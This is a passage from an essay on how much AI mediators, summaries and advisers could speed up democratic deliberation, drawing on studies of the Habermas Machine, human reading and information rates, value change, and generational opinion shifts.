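MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the boldest estimate for fact-finding. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they argue that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. By their estimate, the computing power for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, and better software lets the same chips run ten times as many equally capable copies. The number of AI researchers could therefore grow 25-fold in a year. If AI systems and humans contributed equally at the start of a year, total research effort would be about 13 times as large by the end of it.

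In some fields, thirteen times the effort would bring less than thirteen times the progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the largest gains in fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, and smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also don't expect people to make decisions ten times faster. They imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into a decade, with President Kennedy having only 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in the Cuban missile crisis. For human decision-making, this would be like technology advancing at its actual pace over the century while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They think superintelligent advisers could help a lot, but that human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people can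 make good decisions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of that century's developments includes population ethics, new theories of justice, the animal rights movement, and the wide acceptance of universal human rights. An AI might have written the theories in a week, but the last two needed millions of people to change their minds, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider hard to speed up.

The speed-ups that researchers have measured so far are well short of tenfold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026: *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The evidence is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of what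 METR had found most informative (METR, 2026: *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

A smaller experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), measured working time directly. Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those using Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger.

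Both results come from AI research, where many experiments run on a computer. A computer can also gather some of the facts needed for a constitution. An AI could read every national constitution in a day and list the ones whose amendment rules led to deadlock. But if a draft contains a rule that no country has tried, people may have to use it for several years to find out how politicians exploit it.

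### Translating between groups

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested rewordings to one person in a divisive online political conversation. That person could accept, change or ignore the suggestions. In a randomised trial, the other person rated the conversation more highly when their partner had the assistant, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views in public, though their own policy positions did not change.

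For a temporary constitution, that may be enough. People who keep disagreeing about abortion or taxes have to accept that the other side can campaign and sometimes win, and the assistant increased something close to that tolerance. But the trial measured conversation quality, so it gives no direct evidence that the assistant would shorten a deliberation.

### The Habermas Machine

The best evidence on drafting comes from Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They built an AI mediator and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would agree.

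Participants worked in groups of about five and never talked to each other directly. On a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a round went as follows:

1. Each person spends five minutes writing a short private opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model writes many candidate statements that the group might accept.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, and the system holds a simulated election with these predicted votes.
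4. The members rank the statements that did best, and the winner goes back to them for written criticism.
5. The system uses the criticisms to write new statements in the same way. The members rank these too, and then choose between the old winner and the new one.

To compare the machine with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 groups the mediator, gave them some training and promised a bonus for statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were somewhat longer, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length. But the human mediators weren't professionals and couldn't revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

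The process also changed some minds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and a unanimous group scores 100. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Participants said their view had moved towards the group's in 30 percent of rounds and had not changed in 60 percent.

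Agreement did not change in 75 groups whose members only read each other's opinions and got no group statement. But views seemed to converge about as much when the group preferred the human mediator's statement. So mediation itself may bring people together, whether a person or a machine provides it. Tessler and colleagues think the machine's main advantages are that it is quick, fair and able to handle large groups.

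The AI mediator wrote statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. But a round with the AI still lasted about 15 minutes, because the participants had to write, read and rank. If a human mediator needed four minutes for each of the two drafts, the round would take 23 minutes, so the AI would make the whole round only about 1.5 times as fast.

The researchers also ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, who discussed nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 percent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent. Opinions on Brexit didn't change. Three hours is very fast for nine national controversies, but the assembly left out the fact-finding and expert testimony that usually take up much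 of the time. The machine doesn't check facts either, so its statement may repeat a false belief that everyone in a group shares.

Fast agreement on a text may also be worth less than it looks. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, which he did not think should be organised to produce consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, saying that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that members may endorse it as the result of a fair process without agreeing with all of it. That kind of endorsement would suit a constitution, but it shows only that participants accept the statement, and their underlying dispute may be as strong as before.

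### From five people to a thousand

AI could save the most time in drafting statements for large groups. If a thousand people each write 65 words, a human mediator needs more than four hours to read them at normal speed. For a million people, the reading would take two years of full-time work, and no human could write a statement that reflected all those opinions. Tessler and colleagues thought that one of the larger models available in 2024 could already take in a thousand opinions at once.

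Checking the result is harder. Tessler and colleagues (2026) warn that a system rewarded for approval in a very large group may produce short, bland statements. It may also attribute to people opinions that nobody expressed, and no participant could read a thousand submissions to check. One remedy is to have other AI systems criticise the summary, since there is evidence that AI-written criticisms help people find flaws they would have missed.

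They also suggest building agreement in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table. It would then look for agreement among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten resulting clusters. People could inspect the statements at every stage and see where their table's point had disappeared. If each stage took 15 minutes, the residents would finish in 45 minutes. The same scheme would need ten stages, or two and a half hours, for all 8 billion people.

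Tessler and colleagues say this still needs testing, and the result could depend heavily on who sits where. If a simple majority decided each stage, 216 of the 1,000 residents could control the outcome by holding six of the ten seats at six of the ten tables in six of the ten clusters. The Habermas Machine doesn't count majorities this way, and random seating would prevent anyone from arranging the tables. But random seating also spreads a small minority thinly, so its argument could be lost at the many tables where only one person supports it. The small-group results are encouraging, because the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 36 percent when minorities made up 29 percent of the group.

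People who deliberate this way never meet. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that a policy everyone supports in principle may fail in practice if the people carrying it out don't trust each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, likewise argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. A group that skips dinners and corridor conversations may finish its text sooner but then spend longer arguing about whether its members are following it.

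### How well can AI judge an argument?

A language model can write a hundred objections to a draft clause in a few minutes, but that saves time only if someone can quickly tell which are good. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems reason about questions that have no checkable answer, including some in philosophy.

The index combines three tests. In the main one, a model rates critiques of 560 short texts and is scored on how closely its ratings match those of human experts. The second checks whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't assign a higher probability to "AI systems will be conscious and have legal rights" than to "AI systems will be conscious." The third consists of multiple-choice questions on decision theory.

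Experts disagree somewhat, so the researchers estimate that a perfect judge of arguments would score 85 out of 100 on the main test. That test makes up 60 percent of the index and the other two make up 20 percent each, so the highest realistic score is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of the main test within about a year.

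Other evidence from late 2026 also shows models performing worse than people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's tests were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful.

A model that reached the limit would only agree with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Cooper also rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a model could score higher by learning one philosopher's taste. This is less of a concern because other raters agreed with one another much more than the models agreed with them. Still, the test couldn't identify a model with better judgement than the experts, because it would count every improvement on their ratings as an error.

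*Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* points out that most tests of moral reasoning check whether a model's values resemble those of people in general. Far fewer check whether it can pick out what matters in a situation, apply a moral theory and justify its conclusion. A model could do well on most of these tests by repeating popular opinions, but it would be little use as a moral adviser to an assembly, which already knows what its members think and needs to find out whether their reasons are sound.

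### Does progress in mathematics carry over to ethics?

AI has recently progressed much faster in mathematics than these results suggest it would in philosophy. In 2026, an OpenAI system produced new mathematical results with proofs that others could check independently (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). A computer can check a proof written in a formal language. It accepts a step only if the step follows from earlier steps or the axioms by fixed rules, so a mathematician can rely on the proof without having followed it.

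This lets AI systems work in parallel on a huge scale. If an AI makes 10,000 attempts and one in a thousand succeeds, the checker in mathematics throws out the failures and leaves about ten proofs, but in ethics somebody has to read all 10,000 arguments. In one part of Cooper and colleagues' study, experts spent seven or eight hours discussing about 50 arguments, or roughly nine minutes each. At ten minutes each, going through 10,000 would take ten months of full-time work.

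An imperfect AI judge would still help a lot. If it kept 80 percent of the good arguments and 5 percent of the bad ones (again, invented numbers), people could read the remaining 500 or so in two weeks. But only eight of those would be good, and the judge would have discarded two other good ones. If one of those two contained a decisive objection to the constitution, the assembly might not learn of it until the constitution was in force.

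Checkable answers also make models easier to train, because developers can reward a correct proof automatically, millions of times. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents carry out open-ended research and write papers, which expert reviewers clearly rejected. But they take the possibility of rapid progress seriously and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

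Owen Cotton-Barratt makes a similar distinction in AI alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay for Forethought, he expects AI agents to take over much of the experimental work fairly soon. Conceptual research, which includes working out what to aim for and how to measure it, is harder to automate because there is no clear signal of progress. Specifying what it means for a person to be wiser is conceptual work.

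Cotton-Barratt is mostly uncertain, but he guesses that researchers could automate decent conceptual work fairly directly by collecting good examples and building benchmarks. He suggests, for example, taking a model trained only on old texts and finding methods that let it work out more recent theories for itself.

A version for ethics might train a model on texts written before 1700 and see whether it produces the case against slavery. Success would be impressive, but it would show that the model can predict how people's moral views changed, not that they changed for the better. For today's disputes, we can't check the model's predictions yet because we don't know what people will later believe.

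Some of the progress in mathematics carries over to deliberation. A proof checker can confirm that a moral conclusion follows from its premises, though not that the premises are true. It can also confirm that a voting rule has certain properties. The Habermas Machine, for instance, uses a rule under which nearly identical statements can't split the vote and let a less popular one win. Drafters of a constitution could ask for proof that no sequence of legal amendments would let a minority abolish elections, but people would still have to agree that the formal definition of "abolish elections" covers everything they are afraid of.

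People can rank draft statements by preference, which gives AI a useful signal for learning to write them. The Habermas Machine's designers trained its predictions on such rankings, and their small, dated model did better than a much larger and newer one without special training. AI may therefore get good at writing texts that people approve of long before it gets good at telling which moral arguments are right. That would speed up drafting, but it would also make it easier to win approval for a bad text.

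### Deciding

AI can help people decide, but they still have to think about the question themselves. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that even with AI mediators, participants must read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Good summaries could shorten the reading, and an AI tutor could answer questions that would otherwise wait for the next session. AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, which are *Habermolt*'s subject, could save much more time. But a representative has to predict what its owner would say, so the more people rely on representatives, the closer they come to the computed route and its problems of testing and acceptance.

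Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's abilities. They think these limits can be loosened, and that the useful next question is how. For example, they ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing in clinical trials. For an assembly, the equivalent would be to find out which parts of the members' time improve their decisions and which they spend waiting for documents, translations or the next meeting.

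The factors below are rough judgements based on the evidence so far, and the timings behind them come from small groups and from AI research.

| Task | Likely speed-up factor | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 2 to 10 if the answer comes from reading, calculation or simulation; about 1 if people have to wait and see | Moderate: METR measured gains in AI research, but not in public deliberation |
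| Generating arguments and objections | 100 or more for writing them; 2 to 20 for sifting them | Weak: tests measure how well models judge arguments, not how much time this saves |
| Translating between groups | 1 to 5 | Weak: Argyle and colleagues found better conversations but did not establish a saving in time |
| Drafting common ground | 10 to 100 in small groups; more in large ones | Strong for groups of five; weak for thousands of people |
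| Tallying views | About 1 for votes, which computers already count; 1,000 or more for written opinions | Strong on speed; weak on whether large summaries are faithful |
| Deciding | 1 to 2, unless people delegate the decision | Weak: Habermas Machine participants still spent most of each round reading, writing and ranking |

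## Find the limits set by individual minds

Members of an assembly spend most of their time reading, talking and thinking, and AI can speed these up only as far as the human brain allows. Psychologists have measured some of the brain's limits quite precisely, but the best-measured limits matter least for a constitution.

### How fast people take in words

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. The British Psychological Society points out that the paper itself, at more than 19,000 words, takes about 80 minutes to read at the average speed.

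Eye movements partly limit how fast people can read. A reader's eyes stop about four times a second and can make out seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. At seven letters a stop, that is 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 five-letter words, counting the space after each as a letter. Experimenters can remove the eye movements by flashing words one at a time in the same place, but even then, according to Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?*, the fastest confirmed speed with comprehension is no more than 800 words a minute.

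Listening is slower. Narrators read audiobooks at 140 to 180 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites a review that found comprehension drops slowly as speech speeds up to about 275 words a minute, then drops faster. Switching languages wouldn't help. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that people speak more slowly in languages that pack more information into each syllable. A bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. The languages ranged from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, but all conveyed about 39 bits a second, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*.

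Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people do almost everything at roughly 10 bits a second. An expert typist types ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in its arrangement at about the same rate before they start turning it, which suggests that finger speed isn't what limits the typist. One record holder inspected a cube with about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second.

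| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 12 |
| Listening to English | 13 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking | 39 |

Some of the differences come from the method of counting. If we count one bit per letter, as in the typist's figure, Brysbaert's average reader takes in 20 bits a second, less than the table gives for reading.

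The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", but said the rate could be much higher if it included unconscious processes such as walking (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025). That exception matters little for reading and debating. A bigger problem is that nobody can work out from this rate how long a decision should take. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person can eliminate each second. A juror who thinks for ten hours and then votes guilty has produced one bit, which would take a tenth of a second at this rate, but the rest of her thinking wasn't wasted.

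People can think about only one thing at a time, and this matters more for a deliberation. Meister told Scientific American that the reason is "a deep mystery". Ten members of an assembly can each study a different objection, but then they have to explain them to each other at the speed of speech.

### A shelf of arguments

Suppose ten people each want to understand the main arguments about a constitution, which fill 20 books of 80,000 words each. At 238 words a minute, each person needs 112 hours to read all 1.6 million words. If the group also discusses each book for five hours, each person spends 212 hours, or about six weeks of full-time work.

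An AI could summarise each book in 4,000 words, a twentieth of its length. The table shows how much time this would save, using invented figures for everything except reading speed.

| What each member does | Reading | Discussion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every book | 112 hours | 100 hours | 212 hours |
| Reads only the summaries | 6 hours | 100 hours | 106 hours |
| Reads the summaries and two whole books | 17 hours | 100 hours | 117 hours |
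| Does the same, but the group discusses only its disagreements | 17 hours | 40 hours | 57 hours |

The summaries make reading 20 times faster but only halve the total time, because discussion takes as long as before. If members divide the 20 books among themselves, each book has one reader who can check its summary, and this adds only 11 hours per member. To get the total much below 100 hours, the group has to talk less, and it can do that safely only if the AI has correctly identified what its members disagree about.

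People who read only a summary may learn an author's conclusion but not the objections the author considered. They can then repeat the argument but can't defend it or notice when it fails. Two experiments with students suggest that the effect of AI help depends on whether it leaves people the hard part of the work. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a trial of AI help among nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students practising mathematics. Compared with students who never had AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice even more and largely avoided the harm. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) found that Harvard physics students learned more from a carefully designed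 AI tutor than from a good class, and typically took 49 minutes instead of 60.

The time saved in the Harvard study was under 20 percent, far less than summaries appear to save. Both experiments also used material with known answers, so exams could test whether participants had understood it. An assembly has no such exam, and members who had only read fluent summaries might not realise how little they had understood.

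People also need time between sessions to remember what they learn. In *Spacing Effects in Learning* (Cepeda et al., 2008), more than 1,350 people learned obscure facts in two sessions. On a test almost a year later, people remembered most if the sessions had been about three weeks apart. Sleep probably contributes, since slow-wave sleep primes the brain's outer layer to store long-term memories, according to research listed in BrainFacts' *Can't This Thing Go Any Faster?* (2025). A group that needs 57 hours should not try to finish in one week, but could finish comfortably within two or three months, so limits on reading and memory are compatible with the three-year deliberation assumed earlier.

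### Learning and becoming

Torges uses "learning" to mean reaching more accurate beliefs about questions that have factual answers. People can defer to an AI on these questions immediately, and he expects deference to spread because those who defer quickly will outperform those who don't. Understanding the answers will take longer, but still less time than it would without AI.

Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Torges thinks this requires "engagement, experience, and practice" and takes about as long as a human life. In his crystal example, believing a report about what his wiser self would value wouldn't give him those values. Learning would be enough only if moral facts existed and grasping them overwhelmingly motivated anyone to act on them, which he considers a narrow special case.

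Torges (Forethought's *ForeWord*, 2026) connects this in footnotes to the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative choices. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that teach people something they can't learn in any other way and also change what they care about. A woman can read every study of parenthood and still not know what it would be like to love her own child, so she can't work out in advance how much she would value it. Torges argues that AI simulations don't help, because an AI can only give her second-hand knowledge, and having that knowledge first-hand would mean she had already changed.

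Second-hand knowledge can still help her decide. If an AI correctly tells her that 95 percent of people like her are glad they had children, that is a reason to have a child, but not a decisive one, because parenthood may have given those people the values they now judge it by.

Callard, whose dilemma about new values came up earlier, is more interested in people who change gradually and on purpose. Someone bored by classical music might take a class in it because she hopes to love it. She senses that there is something worth hearing but can't yet say what it is. Callard answers the dilemma by arguing that the later self sets the standard, so the student is trying to live up to the music lover she will become rather than designing her.

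If Callard is right, learning to value something takes time because each stage gives people reasons they couldn't have appreciated at the stage before. An AI teacher could choose pieces for a music student in a better order and perhaps replace ten years of haphazard listening with two. But to learn to love Beethoven's Ninth Symphony, the student would still have to hear it at normal speed, which takes more than an hour.

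Most people wouldn't have to change much to accept a temporary constitution. They can accept a rule for amending laws without caring about anything new. They might have to change more if the draft gave votes to digital minds, and much more to agree on a settled ranking of uses for the long-term future. Torges's argument is therefore a weaker objection to a quick constitution than to a quick ranking.

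### Flaws that time may not fix

Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* questions whether more time would help, even if people learn during it. He thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy and don't realise how bad they are. His examples include early MIRI, an AI safety organisation, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. He says both tried to do as much good as possible while assuming they were competent to work out how. He also thinks people care a great deal about status but rarely discuss it when they plan the future. In his view, they are also easily misled by flattery, hero worship and plausible philosophical arguments. He chose these flaws because they seem hard to fix even with AI help or greater intelligence.

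A simple model with invented numbers shows why extra time may not be enough. Suppose a society has 100 mistaken beliefs about ethics, and every year it corrects a tenth of its mistakes and makes five new ones. It has about 67 mistakes after ten years and about 50 after fifty. The number then stays there because the society makes new mistakes as fast as it corrects old ones. If it made half as many new mistakes each year, the number would eventually fall to 25. AI advisers who flattered people would raise the number of new mistakes, while advisers who pointed out errors would raise the share that people corrected.

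Dai's main hope still depends on time. He hopes that humans have somehow made progress on these flaws over a very long period and will continue if nobody gains the power to stop them. But he says nobody understands how this happened, so there is no known process for AI to speed up. One commenter thinks much of the progress came from people pointing out each other's errors, which works because they have different blind spots. If a few AI systems did a large part of society's thinking, blind spots would be less varied and more errors would go unnoticed.

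Another exchange concerns whether people could recognise a correction to their values. A commenter compares reflection to looking for the prime factors of an enormous number. After a hundred years you have found only 2 and 7. Then somebody tells you another factor, which you can quickly confirm by dividing. Next, the same person hypnotises you into believing that the answer is 2 × 2. A good way of reflecting has to accept the first kind of help and resist the second. The reply is that a number has the same factors however you look for them, whereas people's values may depend partly on how they reflect. If so, people have no test like division to expose a false answer about their values.

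The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote about the long reflection in his book *The Precipice*, responded that he saw Dai's proposal as part of the same project. He also said he wasn't sure how to make the claim that humans are bad at philosophy precise. They still differ on timing. In Ord's book, humanity makes itself safe from catastrophe before the long reflection begins. Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until it has corrected most of its flaws, because people might end the reflection early out of overconfidence or get permanently stuck with bad values.

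Dai's argument applies to the computed route too. He doubts that humans are a safe target for a powerful AI's values, and an extrapolation starts from the same flawed people. It would remove their flaws only if the programmers had recognised and specified those flaws. A temporary constitution is safer on either route because people can amend it, provided they can still discover its mistakes.

### Can anyone hurry becoming?

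Torges gives no measurements to support his claim that becoming takes about as long as a human life, and some changes appear to happen much faster. But if a drug quickly made everyone support a constitution, their support would be worthless. A change is people's own if they chose to begin it, could understand and question their reasons along the way, and could have turned back. Their approval afterwards isn't a good test because the change may have produced it. Torges would similarly judge AI mentors by their methods and the quality of the relationship instead of by results.

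Sudden religious conversions are the most obvious counterexample. According to the Bible, Paul the Apostle went from persecuting Christians to preaching Christianity within days. But a conversion may take much longer than it appears to. In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), the psychologist William James thought that sudden conversions often completed a change that had been developing unconsciously. Converts also often describe the experience as something that happened to them, so they are poor examples of people authoring their own values. They can become authors later by questioning their new values and choosing to keep them, but that also takes time.

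Retreats save calendar time by concentrating the hours. Someone who meditates for ten hours a day completes 100 hours in ten days, which would take more than six months at half an hour a day. Members of a citizens' assembly could spend a month living with people whose lives their draft would change. Participants still reach their own conclusions if they know what to expect, can leave at any time, and decide nothing important until they have been home for a while. Without these conditions, a retreat would combine tiredness, isolation and admiration for a leader, and Dai worries about how easily hero worship and spirituality mislead people.

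An immersive simulation could save more time by leaving out uneventful parts of life. If a year as a refugee contains 300 hours that change how someone thinks about borders (an invented figure), a simulation might present them in two months at five hours a day, with each hour still experienced at normal speed. The participant would rely on the designers to pick the right 300 hours, and a different selection might have changed her mind in the opposite direction. She has a better claim to be the author of her conclusions if she can choose among simulations by designers who disagree with each other and compare them with what real refugees tell her. Even then, the simulation may not convey what it is like to have no way home, because she can switch it off.

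Enhancing the brain may not raise these speed limits much. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the nervous system and passes them to a machine. According to Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Zheng and Meister's study suggests that people would still communicate through such an interface at only about 10 bits a second. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get past the limit. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* likewise warns that recording more of the brain's activity may not help it form its next thought much faster.

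Existing brain-computer interfaces can be much slower than hands. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people moving a pointer with the Brainfingers interface conveyed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second, compared with about 5 to 6 with a mouse. This is only one device, and later ones may do far better. But faster communication would mainly help people learn. Someone who hated his neighbours might use a better memory only to find more reasons to hate them, so learning more might not improve his values.

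Enhancements that act directly on motives could help people become who they want to be faster. Fred, who planned to murder Steve, also wished to become someone who hated nobody, and a treatment that weakened his hatred would give him what he wanted. The decision to take it would be his own, but whether everything that followed was also his own doing would depend on how narrow the treatment's effects were. If it also made him more obedient, he would be less able to object to it.

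Emulated minds, which are software copies of human brains, are the strongest counterexample to Torges. If one could run 1,000 times faster than a living brain, it could go through fifty years of friendships, arguments and regrets in 18 calendar days. Becoming would still take fifty years for the emulation, with nothing skipped. Nobody has built one, and other emulations would have to provide its company, because a three-second sentence from a living person would last 50 minutes for it.

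The emulation could be the full author of its own change. Torges would reply that the emulation is someone else, and that letting it decide for him would be like asking a friend to make all his decisions. His argument is convincing if he is still alive when the emulation finishes, since 18 days will hardly have changed him. The emulation could still advise him. It might know better than any other mentor which experiences would help him, because it started from his values, but he would need to have those experiences at human speed.

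If his biological life had ended when the emulation started, the answer would depend on whether a person can survive as software, which philosophers dispute. Even if he could, the change would be his own only if he had agreed to it. If some people moved to faster hardware and others refused, the population would also have to decide how much say each group gets, since the emulations could go through several lifetimes of political change before the others held their next election.

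## Find the limits set by generational change

A population's values can change even if nobody changes their mind, because older people die and younger people with different opinions grow up. Sociologists call this cohort replacement, a cohort being everyone born in the same period. If most past moral change happened this way, advisers who helped people think faster would not have sped it up much.

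### Separating the two kinds of change

The change in a population's average opinion has two parts:

total change = change within cohorts + cohort replacement.

Suppose that half of a country's adults in 2000 are 45 or older, a realistic share. Some of them support a reform, and a larger share of younger adults do. Over the next twenty years, many of the older group die, and the people who reach adulthood share the younger group's views.

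| | Share of adults, 2000 | Support, 2000 | Share of adults, 2020 | Support, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born before 1955 | 50% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Born in 1955 or later | 50% | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| All adults | 100% | 35% | 100% | 54% |

If nobody had changed their mind, support in 2020 would have been 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 50 = 44 percent. Replacement therefore accounts for 9 of the 19 points. The other 10 come from change within cohorts, since support rose by 10 points in each. This is a net figure, so if a tenth of a cohort had come to support the reform while another tenth had turned against it, the change within that cohort would have been zero.

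Generational replacement can change opinion only so fast. As long as the average age of adults stays the same, their average birth year moves forward by one year every year. If people born in each year are half a point more supportive of a view than those born the year before, replacement adds half a point of support a year, however good the arguments are.

### How rarely adults change their answers for good

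Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, looked for lasting change in Americans' answers to 183 items from the General Social Survey. The respondents had answered three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. Many people give a different answer the second time because they misread the question or were in a different mood. The third answer helps show whether a change lasted. If people's underlying opinions haven't changed, the unusual answer is as likely to be the first as the second, so about half of those who switch should switch back.

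One question was whether a woman who became pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. About 129 would have kept the new answer by chance, and 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1 percent of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds permanently, and answers to this question were among the more changeable. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of lasting change on about 40 percent of the items, and no item showed lasting change in more than 5 percent of the sample. How liberal or conservative people considered themselves was effectively fixed by age 30. Gay rights were the most striking exception.

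Small changes can still add up. If 1 percent of adults changed their minds every two years, all in the same direction, opinion would move by 10 points in twenty years, as much as the change within cohorts in the example. Kiley and Vaisey also acknowledge that their method doesn't count a shift that moves everyone the same way. That is a serious gap for studying moral progress, because a society in which everyone slowly became kinder would look stable.

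Longer studies find more change, but not a lot. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (Lersch, 2023) used surveys that had followed people for up to 36 years and concluded that adults do change lastingly. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, puts the average change at about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years, which would be 3.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. In its own analysis of 609 items from five countries, change during the survey accounted for less than a tenth of the lasting differences between people, on average. On more than 80 percent of the American items, change accounted for less among college graduates than among everyone else. Graduates may differ for other reasons, but this gives little support to the hope that education keeps people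 open to persuasion.

### A fast case and a slow one

In 1988, 11.6 percent of Americans thought same-sex couples should have the right to marry, and by 2016, 59.2 percent did. *Moving a Mountain* (Rosenfeld, 2017) compared this change with those on hundreds of other survey questions and found none on which opinion had changed more, or more quickly. As late as 2008, many scholars had thought the opposition could not be overcome.

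Between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who said that sex between two adults of the same sex was "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 to 58.3 percent. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how acceptance varied with survey year and with birth year. They calculated the change within cohorts by multiplying the effect of one survey year by the number of years in each period. They calculated the change from cohort replacement by multiplying the effect of one birth year by the rise in the average birth year.

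| Period | Change within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 points (−0.3 a year) | +4.8 points (+0.3 a year) |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 points (+0.9 a year) | +4.9 points (+0.4 a year) |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 points (+1.3 a year) | +8.2 points (+0.5 a year) |

The estimates come from straight lines fitted to uneven data, so they don't add up exactly to the observed change. Until 1991 the two effects cancelled out, so the average showed almost no change. Over the full 45 years, replacement contributed 17.4 points, or about 0.4 a year. At that pace, replacement alone would have taken 120 years to produce the whole rise. Lee and Mutz (2018), in *Changing Attitudes Toward Same-Sex Marriage*, used surveys that followed the same people from 2008 to 2016 and also conclude that opinion moved too fast for replacement to be the only cause.

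Opinion changed more slowly on whether public libraries should ban communist books. In 1972, 42 percent of Americans favoured a ban, including 55 percent of those born before 1928 but only 25 percent of those aged 26 or younger. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* reports that 47 years later only a quarter of Americans favoured a ban, although views within each of these cohorts had hardly changed. Support fell by 17 points, again about 0.4 a year. Generational replacement therefore changed opinion at nearly the same rate on both issues, and opinion on same-sex relationships moved faster because living people also changed their minds.

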